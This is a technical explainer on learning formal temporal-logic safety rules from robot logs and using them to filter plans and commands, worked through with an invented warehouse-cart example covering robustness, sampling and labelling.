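# Learning Formal Safety Rules from Robot Logs to Filter Plans and Commands

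## What a learned rule filter is and how it fits into a robot

A learned rule filter is software inside a robot that checks each action against a set of rules before the robot takes it, then allows, changes or blocks the action. A learning program derives the rules from records of earlier operation. The rules are written in a formal language, which is precise enough for a computer to decide whether a given stretch of behaviour obeys them. Engineers want such a filter because the software that chooses a robot's actions is often too complicated to prove correct in advance, but a person can read a short list of rules and a program can check them.

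Learned rule filters combine rule learning and filtering, two fields that developed separately and are still often tested separately. Many of the filters tested on real machines enforce hand-written rules, and many of the rules learned from data have never run inside a filter.

### The loop and the two places for a filter

A robot repeats one cycle while it runs. Sensors measure the surroundings, and software turns the measurements into an estimate of the robot's state, such as its position, its speed and the distance to the nearest person. A planner then proposes a plan, a sequence of future actions or positions. A controller turns the next piece of the plan into a control command, a single instruction to the motors for the next instant. The motors carry out the command, and the cycle starts again with new measurements.

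A filter can check whole plans after the planner or single commands after the controller. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes working designs of both kinds. In fail-safe motion planning, a vehicle follows its planned trajectory only while a second trajectory, branching off the first, can still bring it to a state where it stays safe from then on. Filters built on control barrier functions check single commands and override any that would take the robot out of a region that a mathematical model marks as safe.

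A plan filter can catch problems several seconds ahead, but it relies on a prediction that may be wrong, and the controller may not follow the plan exactly. A command filter uses fresh measurements and makes the final check before a command reaches the motors, but it must decide within one control cycle and may find the problem when no good command remains. A robot can use both. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) shows an uncrewed aircraft with a filter at each of four levels: the inner loop that keeps the aircraft stable, guidance commands, waypoints, and the allocation of mission tasks.

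Robots can also have cruder protections at lower levels of control. *Methods and Apparatus to Generate Acceptability Criteria for Autonomous Systems Plans*, an Intel patent application (Leon, Turek and colleagues, 2019), compares three kinds of protection. A mechanical torque limit holds unless the robot breaks, but it is the same in every situation. Firmware that monitors the motor current can shut the robot down, but someone then has to reset it. Software can use external sensor data to predict what a command will do before the robot executes it. A rule filter is protection of this third kind.

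### A warehouse cart as the running example

In this example, a warehouse cart records its distance d to the nearest person and its speed v every 0.5 s. The full record is the log. A trace is a time-stamped sequence of values, here a part of the log in which the cart approaches someone standing still. The numbers are invented.

| Time (s) | d (m) | v (m/s) | d below 2 m? | v at most 0.5 m/s? | Rule |
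|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 | no | no | holds |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 | no | no | holds |
| 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.8 | no | no | holds |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 | yes | yes | holds |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | yes | no | broken |

The two questions in the table are predicates, yes-or-no statements about the state. A rule combines predicates and specifies when they must hold. The candidate rule for the cart is that v is at most 0.5 m/s whenever d is below 2 m. Signal temporal logic, the formal language that most of this work uses for sensor data, also adds a number, called robustness, to the verdict to show how narrowly a trace passed or failed. A monitor is software that evaluates the rule on a trace and reports the result. A filter contains a monitor and acts on that result. If the filter is placed after the planner, the monitor evaluates a predicted trace. The last row of the table could then be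 a forecast, and the filter would refuse the plan before the cart moved. If the filter is placed after the controller, it applies the rule to the current d and the commanded speed. At 1.8 m, it would refuse a command for 0.7 m/s or reduce it to 0.5 m/s.

A filter can make two kinds of error. A false accept is an unsafe plan or command that the filter lets through. Suppose the cart is 2.1 m from a person and moving at 1.5 m/s. The rule allows this because d is not below 2 m. But to slow to 0.5 m/s by the 2 m line, the cart would have to decelerate over 10 cm at 10 m/s², about the acceleration of gravity. If its brakes are weaker than that, the filter should have rejected the command. A false reject is a safe plan or command that the filter refuses. For example, if the nearest person is 1.5 m away behind a steel fence, the cart could pass safely at 0.8 m/s, but the filter would prevent it.

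Moving the threshold from 2 m to 3 m would remove some false accepts and add false rejects, which Hobbs and colleagues call missed detections and false alarms. The right balance depends on the machine. They give lift doors as an example where reopening needlessly does little harm but failing to detect a person does a lot. For a fighter aircraft, they put the acceptable rate of false alarms very low because an unnecessary manoeuvre interrupts the mission.

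### From log to verdict

Building and using a rule filter follows a fixed order. First, a robot or a fleet of robots records its operation. Engineers cut the log into traces and, where they can, label them as nominal or violation data. Nominal data come from ordinary operation in which nothing unsafe is known to have happened, and violation data come from accidents, near misses or other behaviour that someone has labelled unsafe. The engineers also choose the predicates, or at least the quantities that predicates may use. A learning program then searches for rules that fit the labelled traces. Sometimes it learns only the thresholds of a rule whose form is fixed, and sometimes it learns the form as well. People and software check the rules, and those that pass go onto the robot. In each cycle, the filter takes the current state and the proposed plan or command, works out which predicates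 hold, evaluates the rules and returns a verdict. If it rejects the plan or command, something else has to take over, usually a simpler fallback controller.

### Specification mining

The learning half of this path comes from software engineering. *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data* (2024) defines specification mining as inferring a system's properties from observations of its behaviour. The term goes back to 2002, when Ammons, Bodík and Larus, in *Mining Specifications*, tried to spare programmers from writing the rules that a program must follow when it calls a software library. In one example, they recorded the calls of a program that serves network connections, grouped the calls that concerned the same connection, and fitted a probabilistic state machine to the sequences. Then they deleted the transitions that the program rarely took. The remaining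 transitions gave a rule for the correct order of calls, ending with closing the connection. A verification tool could use this rule to search other paths through the code for one that left a connection open.

Deleting the rare transitions is the step that matters for robots, because it assumes that common behaviour is mostly correct. Ammons and colleagues made this assumption because they had no labels marking which traces were correct. They showed that without further assumptions the problem has no solution, since any set of traces is compatible with any rule. They also expected a programmer to inspect the mined rule before anyone relied on it. The assumption is reasonable for a program that has passed its tests, but less so for a cart. If the carts in one warehouse habitually pass people at 0.8 m/s, that speed is common behaviour whether or not it is safe, and the emergency stops that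 matter most are among the rarest events in the log.

### Runtime assurance and Auto GCAS

The filtering half comes from control engineering, where it is called runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues describe a primary controller that has not been fully verified, such as a neural network or a human pilot. Around it they place a monitor and a backup controller that replaces or modifies unsafe commands. This layer depends on the machine's state and the proposed command, not on how the primary controller chose that command, so engineers can replace the primary controller without repeating the safety verification.

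Their main example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on the F-16 fighter. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its central rule is to act when the predicted path of its recovery manoeuvre would come within a buffer distance of the terrain. The Air Force Research Laboratory, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin, in *Auto GCAS*, counts 13 pilots. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that both organisations helped to develop the system.

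The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order was critical to getting the system accepted. One pilot indicated that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Auto GCAS's rules are hand-written, so its record is not evidence about learned rules, but one of its thresholds did come from recorded behaviour. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used the pilots' timing and ratings to decide that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 s to spare.

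Few systems combine the two fields completely. Leon and colleagues proposed learning rules from operating data and using them to accept or reject commands. In *LogicGuard* (2025), a language model receives the trace of a robot's failed run and writes temporal-logic rules that block actions in later runs. Some of these rules serve efficiency rather than safety, such as a rule against grasping an object that is already in its place. *RoboSafe* (2025) also checks actions at run time, but it infers its timed predicates from the instruction the robot received rather than from logs.

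### Why learn the rules, and why write them by hand

Leon and colleagues argue that a hand-tuned set of rules may miss limits that the robot needs, or constrain it more than its task requires, and that engineers commonly retune such sets for each task. The cart's 2 m rule may be too cautious for a wide loading bay and not cautious enough for a blind corner. In *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, a survey of methods for mining temporal-logic rules, Neider and Roy (2025) call the manual work tedious and error-prone and describe missing specifications as a major bottleneck for formal methods in general. Rules can instead be learned from recorded data, and *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) observes that engineers often have large stores of traces and logs where they lack specifications.

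Hand-written rules, though, have an author who can explain each clause and answer for it. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) reviews work that translates the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and its German version into temporal logic, in one case using legal and engineering analysis to fix the meaning of each predicate. If a car breaks such a rule, a court can trace the rule back to a legal text, but a threshold of 0.5 m/s chosen by an optimiser has no comparable source.

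A written rule can also cover an event that has never happened, which is where log data are weakest. *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026), which learns rules for aircraft on airport surfaces, reports that records of normal operation are plentiful but records of failures are sparse. Neider and Roy note that collecting more failures can be infeasible or dangerous. Learning from good behaviour alone is an ill-posed problem, because the simplest rule that every good trace satisfies is the one that permits everything. If the carts in the log never exceeded 0.4 m/s near a person, the log fits a limit of 0.4 m/s, a limit of 0.5 m/s and no limit at all. Gabel and Su write in *Testing Mined Specifications* that generalising from observations is logically unsound and that tools for mining software rules commonly produce false specifications.

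The two camps are closer in practice than they sound here. Wang and colleagues still have experts set the list of predicates that a rule may use, and they scored their learned rules on aviation data rather than running them in a filter. The argument for learning looks strongest where an engineer knows the form of the rule but not its numerical values, as with the cart, and weakest for rare events that no log contains.

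### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who describe these systems tend not to distinguish between saying that a rule is formal, that a rule set has passed a check, and that the robot is safe. For instance, Leon and colleagues list "guaranteed safe execution" as a benefit of having a rule set in formally verifiable form.

Calling a rule formal means only that its meaning is exact. "Whenever d is below 2 m, v is at most 50 m/s" is as formal as the same rule with a sensible speed limit. The term "safety specification" can also mislead, because in formal methods it covers any requirement that some undesired outcome never happen. Mehdipour and colleagues give "stay in lane for all times" as an example, although changing lanes is often acceptable.

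A check establishes more, but only relative to what the rule is checked against. It might show that the cart's rule agrees with all the labelled traces, or that it does not conflict with another rule, such as one requiring at least 0.8 m/s in the main aisle. (Those two rules do conflict when a person is standing in the aisle.) A rule set can pass verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, and still fail validation, which checks whether it meets its users' needs.

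Whether the cart is safe around people depends on much that the rule does not mention. The cart at 2.1 m and 1.5 m/s broke no rule. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model of the machine are invalid once the real machine deviates significantly from the model. Wan and colleagues similarly require the criteria, state estimate and assumed dynamics of any formal verifier to match the task. If someone crouches behind a pallet and the sensor returns the distance to a worker 4 m away, the cart can pass within inches of the crouching person at full speed and still satisfy the rule at every sample. Unless somebody reports the near miss, that trace goes into the log as nominal data.

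## Writing safety rules in a formal language

The cart's rule, that v is at most 0.5 m/s whenever d is below 2 m, is nearly formal, but "whenever" is ambiguous. It could mean that the cart must already be within the speed limit when d drops below 2 m, or that it may take a moment to brake. The same trace can satisfy one reading and violate the other. Formal languages for rules differ mainly in how they treat time and in whether a rule can mention numbers and individual objects. Hand-written and learned rules use the same languages, although most published examples are hand-written.

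### From simple limits to temporal logic

The simplest rule is a limit that must hold at every instant, such as "v is at most 1.5 m/s". Most of the driving papers that Mehdipour and colleagues reviewed specify only such limits, typically a minimum clearance or staying on the road. These limits cannot express a requirement that one event follow another.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds order. It starts from predicates, which it calls atomic propositions, such as "a person is near", whether the answer comes from a distance sensor or from software that interprets camera images. "And", "or", "not" and "if" combine the propositions, and four operators relate one step to later ones:

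- X A ("next"): A is true at the next step.
- G A ("always"): A is true now and at every later step.
- F A ("eventually"): A is true now or at some later step.
- A U B ("until"): B becomes true at some point, and A is true at every step before that.

Mehdipour and colleagues give the example G(por → (sd U pos)), which means that at all times, if a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until she reaches the pavement. Operators can also be nested, as in G F A, which means that A keeps recurring. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) use this formula in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* to make a robot return repeatedly to its charger.

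LTL specifies the order of events but not the time between them, so a car that takes an hour to slow down for the pedestrian satisfies the formula if she is still on the road. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds a time interval to each operator. At time t, G[a,b] A means that A is true at every moment from t+a to t+b, and F[a,b] A means that A is true at at least one of those moments. A U[a,b] B means that B is true at some moment in that interval and A is true from t up to that moment. "Slow down and come to a complete stop within 5 seconds" becomes sd U[0,5] stop.

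The definition of "A until B" varies slightly between works. Tumova and colleagues do not require A to hold at the moment B becomes true. Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, do require it, and another common version ignores A at the starting moment. A cart that is speeding at the first sample and slow afterwards breaks the rule "v is at most 0.5 until d is at least 2" under the first two definitions but can satisfy it under the third. Anyone who learns a rule with one tool and runs it in another has to check which definition each tool uses.

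Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which replaces the atomic propositions with conditions on measured values. Each predicate has the form f ≥ 0, where f is a function of the state. "At least 2 m away" is d − 2 ≥ 0, and "at most 0.5 m/s" is 0.5 − v ≥ 0. Since "if A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", the strict reading of the cart rule is

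G (d ≥ 2 or v ≤ 0.5)

and the reading that allows half a second for braking is

G (d ≥ 2 or F[0,0.5] (v ≤ 0.5)).

The second formula doesn't require the cart to stay slow near a person. A cart that alternates between 0.4 and 1.2 m/s at successive samples satisfies it, because a slow sample comes half a second after every fast one. Maler and Ničković give a pattern that avoids this problem, in which a signal must drop below a limit within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay there for at least 300. For the cart, this could be F[0,0.5] G[0,2] (v ≤ 0.5), which requires it to slow to 0.5 m/s or less within half a second and then stay there for two seconds.

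Basic STL also cannot compare a signal with its own past. The rule "The cart must be slower than it was half a second ago" needs the speed v at two times in one predicate, but a predicate can use only the current state. Engineers can express such a rule by adding the earlier speed to the state as an extra variable.

### Rules about objects

The variable d is the distance to the nearest person only, though there may be several people nearby. Suppose one person stands 1.5 m away behind a steel fence and another stands 1.9 m away with no fence. If engineers exempt fenced people by adding the predicate "the nearest person is behind a fence", the cart may pass the second person at full speed.

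First-order logic avoids this by using variables that stand for objects. A first-order clause is a rule with a conclusion and a list of conditions:

unsafe(C) if cart(C) and person(P) and distance(C, P) < 2 and speed(C) > 0.5 and not fenced(C, P).

The clause applies to every cart C and every person P, so the fence exempts the cart from the rule only with respect to the person behind it. Inductive logic programming, a family of methods that learn rules from positive and negative examples, produces clauses of this kind. A plain clause does not represent time, so a timed version needs a time variable or a temporal operator around the clause.

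STL formulas lack such variables. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, describe STL and similar logics as the quantifier-free part of first-order temporal logic, meaning the part without "for every" and "there is" over objects. Mehdipour and colleagues found only a few driving papers that use such quantifiers. Bakhirkin, Ferrère and colleagues (2018), in *The First-Order Logic of Signals*, took another approach and combined first-order logic with arithmetic on the signals themselves. They proved that an algorithm can always decide whether a given signal satisfies a formula in their language, which is all a monitor needs. They also proved that no algorithm can decide for every formula whether some signal satisfies it, which is what an engineer needs to know to check whether a learned rule contradicts itself.

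### Automata

Some rules are easier to follow as an automaton, which can be drawn as a diagram of states joined by arrows. For example, a rule might require a cart that has made an emergency stop to stand still until an operator resets it. An automaton for this rule has three states: running, held and violated. An emergency stop moves the automaton from running to held, and a reset moves it back. If the cart moves in the held state, the automaton goes to violated and stays there. The monitor stores only the current state and follows one arrow per step, however long the cart has been operating.

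Software can translate any LTL formula into an automaton that reads infinite sequences. Such automata are strictly more expressive than LTL, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. For instance, an automaton can require a signal lamp to be on at every second step and leave the other steps free, but no LTL formula over the lamp alone can express this rule. Timed rules need automata with clocks, and *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) describes a translation from STL formulas into such automata.

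The number of states in the automaton for an LTL formula can grow exponentially with the formula's length, and a person cannot review a diagram with hundreds of states.

### Robustness

A yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a cart that passes someone at 0.51 m/s from one that passes at 5 m/s. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed a number instead. In their example, a signal that drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Two signals satisfy this rule, but one barely exceeds 10, and a little noise makes it fail. They define a signal's robustness degree as its distance from the nearest signal with the opposite verdict, positive if the signal satisfies the rule and negative if it does not.

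That distance is usually too hard to compute, so Fainekos and Pappas gave a recursive estimate for MTL, and Donzé and Maler restated it for STL. The calculation starts from the predicates and works outwards:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f ≥ 0 | the value of f at t |
| not A | minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | the larger of the two |
| G[a,b] A | the smallest robustness of A between t+a and t+b |
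| F[a,b] A | the largest robustness of A between t+a and t+b |
| A U[a,b] B | for each moment s between t+a and t+b, the smaller of B's robustness at s and A's lowest robustness before s; then the largest of these results |

"And" and "always" take the minimum because one failure violates them, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one success satisfies them. As before, a positive value means the rule is satisfied and a negative value means it is violated. Fainekos and Pappas leave zero undecided because it doesn't show whether the boundary itself satisfies the rule. Donzé and Maler count zero as satisfied. A cart moving at exactly 0.5 m/s, 1.8 m from a person, has a value of zero, so the filter's designer has to decide whether zero satisfies the rule.

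The estimate can understate the margin but never overstates it. For example, suppose a signal x stays at 0 and the rule requires x to lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover everything from −2 to 2, so the true margin is 2, but the recursion evaluates each range separately and returns 1. For a filter, understating the margin is better than overstating it.

For the cart, four samples taken 0.5 s apart give the following values.

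| Time (s) | d (m) | v (m/s) | d − 2 | 0.5 − v | Strict rule | 0.5 s to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Minimum | | | | | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Under the strict rule each row takes the larger of d − 2 and 0.5 − v, and "always" takes the smallest row. The result is −0.1, a violation at the third sample, where the cart is inside 2 m and still doing 0.6 m/s. Under the relaxed rule, each row may also use the value of 0.5 − v at the next sample. The third row then borrows the 0.1 from the fourth, and the whole trace passes with +0.1. (The last row has no next sample, so it uses only its own value. How to judge a trace that ends before its time window does is a question for plan checking.)

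The minimum also discards information, since a trace with one bad sample gets the same score as a trace with fifty equally bad ones. *Average-based Robustness* (2019) describes variants that average over time or smooth the minimum and maximum so that an optimiser can work with them. It warns that the smoothed versions lose soundness, meaning the sign of the score no longer guarantees the verdict. That may be tolerable while a program is searching for a rule, but a filter that decides by the sign should use the plain minimum.

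### Metres against metres per second

The value in the third row of the table is the larger of −0.2 and −0.1, but the first number is in metres and the second in metres per second, so comparing them has no physical meaning. If the cart's software recorded speed in km/h, the comparison would be between −0.2 and −0.36, and the robustness of the strict rule would change from −0.1 to −0.2 even though the cart had behaved the same way. Changing units never changes the sign of the robustness, but it can change its size and which predicate determines it.

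Donzé and Maler prove that if a trace has robustness r, changing the predicates' values by less than r cannot alter the verdict. The same r applies to all predicates, so a robustness of 0.1 covers errors of less than 10 cm and less than 0.1 m/s, whether or not the sensors' errors are in that proportion.

The usual remedy is to divide each predicate's value by a typical size before comparing. Suppose the cart's distance readings can be off by up to 0.2 m and its speed readings by up to 0.05 m/s. Divided by these errors, the third row becomes the larger of −1 and −2, so the strict rule scores −1. The smallest change that would remove the violation is now a change in distance equal to the full sensor error of 0.2 m. The relaxed rule scores +1, and its smallest margin now occurs at the second sample, where the cart is only 0.2 m outside the zone, instead of at the third and fourth. A score above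 1 now means that sensor errors within the assumed bounds cannot change the verdict. Engineers set these bounds by judgement, so if a learning program chooses thresholds by robustness, its choices depend on that judgement too.

### What happens between samples, and when the timing slips

A log records only samples, so a robot can break a safety rule and hurt someone between them. Fainekos and Pappas give a condition under which a verdict on the samples also holds for the continuous motion. The rule's time intervals must be tightened somewhat, and the robustness must exceed the most that the signal can change within one sampling step. If samples are half a second apart, a cart approaching a standing person at 1.2 m/s moves 0.6 m between them, so a margin of 0.1 m is far too small. The cart must either sample faster or keep a larger margin. Sparse samples can also make a rule pass when there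 is nothing to check. For example, G[1,2] A is true of any trace with no sample between 1 and 2 seconds.

The robustness in the table measures errors in value, but a trace can also fail because something happens late. Donzé and Maler therefore defined time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. For example, the trace scored +0.1 on the relaxed cart rule. If the speed values arrive one sample later than the distance values, the score falls to −0.1, because the third sample then pairs d = 1.8 with v = 0.9 and the next speed is only down to 0.6.

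Real robots have measurement and timing errors at the same time, so checking each separately is too optimistic. A trace might tolerate 0.2 m of error with perfect timing and half a second of delay with perfect measurements, yet fail with half of each at once. Schön and Lindemann compute the set of best possible trade-offs between the two tolerances instead of a single number. Exact computation is intractable for most STL formulas, so they give a recursive method that errs on the cautious side. They used it to judge traces from a simulated F-16 avoiding a no-fly zone and from recorded driving data, but did not test it as a filter.

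### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction between safety and liveness properties precise. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has an identifiable point after which nothing can repair the violation. For example, a single bad sample is enough to violate "The cart never exceeds 0.5 m/s within 2 m of a person." A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of an execution can be continued so that the property holds, which means no finite log can show a violation. "The cart eventually reaches the loading dock" is a liveness property because the cart might still arrive, however long it has taken so far.

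Many rules combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their example is "until". The rule "The cart stands still until an operator resets it" contains the safety property that the cart does not move before a reset and the liveness property that a reset eventually comes. The three-state automaton above enforces only the safety property. Alpern and Schneider's *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* gives tests that use an automaton's structure to tell safety properties from liveness properties.

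A filter always works with a finite trace, so it can reject behaviour only for breaking a safety property. It can never reject anything for breaking the rule "eventually reach the dock". By contrast, "reach the dock within ten minutes" is formally a safety property, because after ten minutes the failure is final. But the filter can't detect that failure until the time has run out. Similarly, under the relaxed cart rule, the monitor can't detect a failure to slow down until half a second after the cart should have begun. To prevent a violation, the filter has to predict it or enforce a stricter rule that leaves room to brake.

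A system can satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. Lamport notes in *Liveness* that a program satisfies mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes never use a shared resource at once, if no process ever uses the resource. A cart that never leaves its charger likewise satisfies every speed limit near people. Someone therefore has to measure separately whether the filtered cart still does its job.

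### Choosing a language

The languages trade expressiveness against the cost of checking and the difficulty of learning.

| Language | What it can express | Checking one trace | What a learner must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple limits | a bound at every instant | one comparison per sample | one number per limit |
| LTL | the order of events | one automaton step per sample, after a translation that may be large | which operators to use and how to nest them |
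| MTL | order and deadlines | also needs a memory as long as the time windows | also the time bounds |
| STL | deadlines and thresholds on measured values | as MTL, with arithmetic for robustness | also the thresholds |
| First-order clauses | relations between any number of objects | one check per combination of objects | which predicates to join, and which objects they share |
| Automata | all of LTL and more | one step per sample | the states and every arrow between them |

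Checking a trace is the easy part in every row, at least for rules of modest size. Fainekos and Pappas found that robustness adds only a distance calculation for each predicate to ordinary true-or-false monitoring. For a range such as "between 0 and 2 m", this calculation takes the smaller of two numbers. For clauses, the number of checks grows with the number of objects in the scene. With ten carts and twenty people, a rule about one person and one cart has 200 pairs to check, and a rule about two people and a cart has 3,800 combinations. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2017) monitored STL rules while simulations were still running and saved far more simulation time than the monitoring added. They used engineers' computers, so their result does not show whether a small robot could finish these checks within one control cycle.

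Proving a property of all possible behaviour is much harder than checking one trace. Tumova and colleagues note that verification is generally decidable for LTL but generally undecidable for STL. They describe MTL as a compromise that still allows the use of discrete graphs. Moving to STL therefore makes it harder to verify a learned rule set before it goes onto the robot.

Researchers have learned both LTL and STL rules from examples, and the task gets harder as more of the rule is unknown. Thresholds are the easiest part to learn because robustness shows which way to move them. On the four samples above, raising the speed limit from 0.5 to 0.6 m/s steadily raises the strict rule's score from −0.1 to 0. Lowering the distance limit from 2 to 1.9 m changes nothing, since the speed still determines the score. Time bounds have a less gradual effect. With samples 0.5 s apart, allowing 0.4 s for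 braking changes nothing, while allowing 0.5 s flips the verdict. A formula's structure has no comparable slope to guide the learner, and searching for the right structure can take a lot of computation.

For a rule like the cart's, an STL formula of fixed form looks like the best choice, because it leaves two or three numbers to learn and a warehouse manager can read the result. First-order clauses are worth the extra effort when exceptions depend on particular objects, as with the person behind the fence. Automata are worth it when the rule is a procedure, such as restarting after an emergency stop.

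## Turning robot logs into examples of safe and unsafe behaviour

A learning program needs traces in which every variable has a value at the same instants, and usually a label that marks each trace as safe or unsafe. A raw log is a set of streams from different sensors, each with its own clock and rate, and it doesn't mark the dangerous moments. Engineers have to align the streams and add any labels the program needs, and their choices can change which rule it learns.

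### Preparing the traces

Engineers first need to align the sensors' clocks. Suppose the cart's laser scanner timestamps each distance 0.3 s late. At 1.2 m/s the cart covers 0.36 m in that time, so as it approaches a person, the log puts it 0.36 m farther away than it was. Engineers can run all sensors from one clock, or work out the offset afterwards from an event that several sensors recorded, such as a hard stop. *Rethinking the Safety Case for Risk-Aware Social Embodied Intelligence* (Patrikar, 2025) describes TartanAviation, a time-synchronised dataset of images, audio and aircraft positions around airports. A pilot's radio call helps predict where an aircraft will go only if the call is matched to the aircraft's position at that moment.

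Next, engineers resample the streams to a common rate, and a slow rate can hide a violation. In the four-sample trace used earlier to calculate robustness, the cart violated the strict rule at 1.0 s, when it was 1.8 m from a person and moving at 0.6 m/s. If the engineers save storage by keeping every second sample, starting at 0.5 s, two samples remain: 2.2 m at 0.9 m/s, and 1.5 m at 0.4 m/s. Both satisfy the rule, so the resampled trace shows no violation and its robustness rises from −0.1 to +0.1.

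Whether the trace passes also depends on how they fill the gap between samples. If they hold each value until the next sample, the trace still passes. If they draw straight lines between the samples, the cart enters the 2 m zone at about 0.8 s and stays above 0.5 m/s until 1.3 s, so the trace fails for half a second. Neither method would recover a burst of speed that began and ended between two samples.

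Extending a rule from samples to continuous motion also changes its time limits. In *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (2009), an "until" rule with a window from l to u samples ahead becomes one with a window from l − 2 to u + 1 sampling periods. For the cart, a window of 2 to 4 samples, nominally 1 to 2 s, becomes 0 to 2.5 s.

Engineers then cut the record into episodes. In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) simulated one car following another in drives that averaged 1,748 time steps. They compared their method with three earlier ones that need traces of equal length. For those three, they cut each drive into every possible window of a fixed length and labelled each window separately. With the shortest windows, 15 steps, an average drive gives 1,734 windows. A violation that lasts one step falls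 in at most 15 of them, under 1%, so cutting makes unsafe examples even rarer. A window that ends just before a crash also counts as safe, even if it contains the mistake that caused the crash. For their own method, they removed only the last 100 steps of each drive and kept the full drive's label, so the program learns to recognise a drive that is about to become unsafe.

Software then computes the predicates, some of which require a record of earlier events. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) worked with recordings of real robot arms that didn't mark when the arm was holding something, so they used the gripper's signal. A value above 0.5 counts as holding, and a value below 0.15 counts as releasing if the arm held something earlier. The gap between the two thresholds keeps small fluctuations from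 switching the predicate back and forth. A gripper that closes on nothing would presumably also count as holding.

### Where the labels come from

A collision is the clearest evidence that something went wrong, but it does not identify the cause. If a forklift hits a stationary cart, a program that treats the cart's trace as unsafe may learn to forbid standing still. The label also covers the whole trace, although perhaps only two seconds of it were dangerous. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) addresses this by treating safe and unsafe labels differently. It divides the space of possible states into cells and marks every cell that a safe trace passes through as safe. An unsafe trace shows only that at least one of its cells is unsafe, so it may not determine whether any particular cell is safe.

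Near misses are more common than collisions, but someone has to define them. If engineers label every pass within 1 m at more than 0.5 m/s as a near miss, the program will mostly relearn those two thresholds. Relying on workers' reports instead leaves out near misses that went unnoticed or unreported.

Human takeovers, in which an operator stops the robot or takes control, record the judgement of someone who was there. Operators also take over because they are impatient or want the cart somewhere else, which causes safe behaviour to be labelled unsafe. If an operator is looking at a phone and misses a danger, unsafe behaviour is labelled safe. The time of a takeover does not reliably mark when the danger began, because operators take time to react. Because the takeover changes what happens next, the log cannot show whether the cart would have stopped by itself.

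Experts can label actions that nobody took. In *The Case for Negative Data*, Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) showed people a picture of a driving scene with a short description and asked them to judge ten possible actions, such as braking or merging left. But a person cannot measure a stopping distance from a still picture, so these labels are better for choosing between kinds of action than for setting a threshold in metres.

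The easiest way to label logs is to assume that uneventful operation was safe. Wang and colleagues do this when they treat routine airport traffic as free of violations. If the learner must find a rule that every safe trace satisfies, a single mislabelled trace can make the rule much too loose. For example, if a cart once passed a person at 1.1 m/s and nobody was hurt, the learned speed limit cannot be below 1.1 m/s. Anyone able to edit the log could loosen the rule in the same way.

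In simulation, software can label traces with a hand-written rule because the simulator has every object's true position. Nesterini and colleagues required a car to stay between 5 and 15 m behind the one it was following. The upper limit is a rough sign of danger. A larger gap isn't necessarily unsafe, but they found that it occurred when the car had hit an obstacle.

### Why safe examples alone cannot fix a rule

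The rules "everything is allowed" and "only what the log contains is allowed" both fit any set of safe traces, but the second would stop the cart as soon as it did anything new. To choose a less extreme rule, a learner needs an assumption that does not come from the data.

Suppose the log contains only safe traces, in which the cart always slows to 0.4 m/s near people, and the learner has to find c in the rule "v is at most c whenever d is below 2 m".

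| What the learner assumes or has | Limits it can return |
|---|---|
| nothing more | 0.4 m/s, any higher limit, or none |
| the simplest rule is right | no limit |
| the rule that permits least is right | 0.4 m/s |
| the cart was in a hurry and went as fast as the rule allowed | 0.4 m/s |
| one extra trace, at 0.7 m/s, with the label "unsafe" | from 0.4 to just under 0.7 m/s |

The third row depends on the fixed form of the rule. Without that form, the strictest rule would require a speed of exactly 0.4 m/s, and a cart that stopped for a person would violate it.

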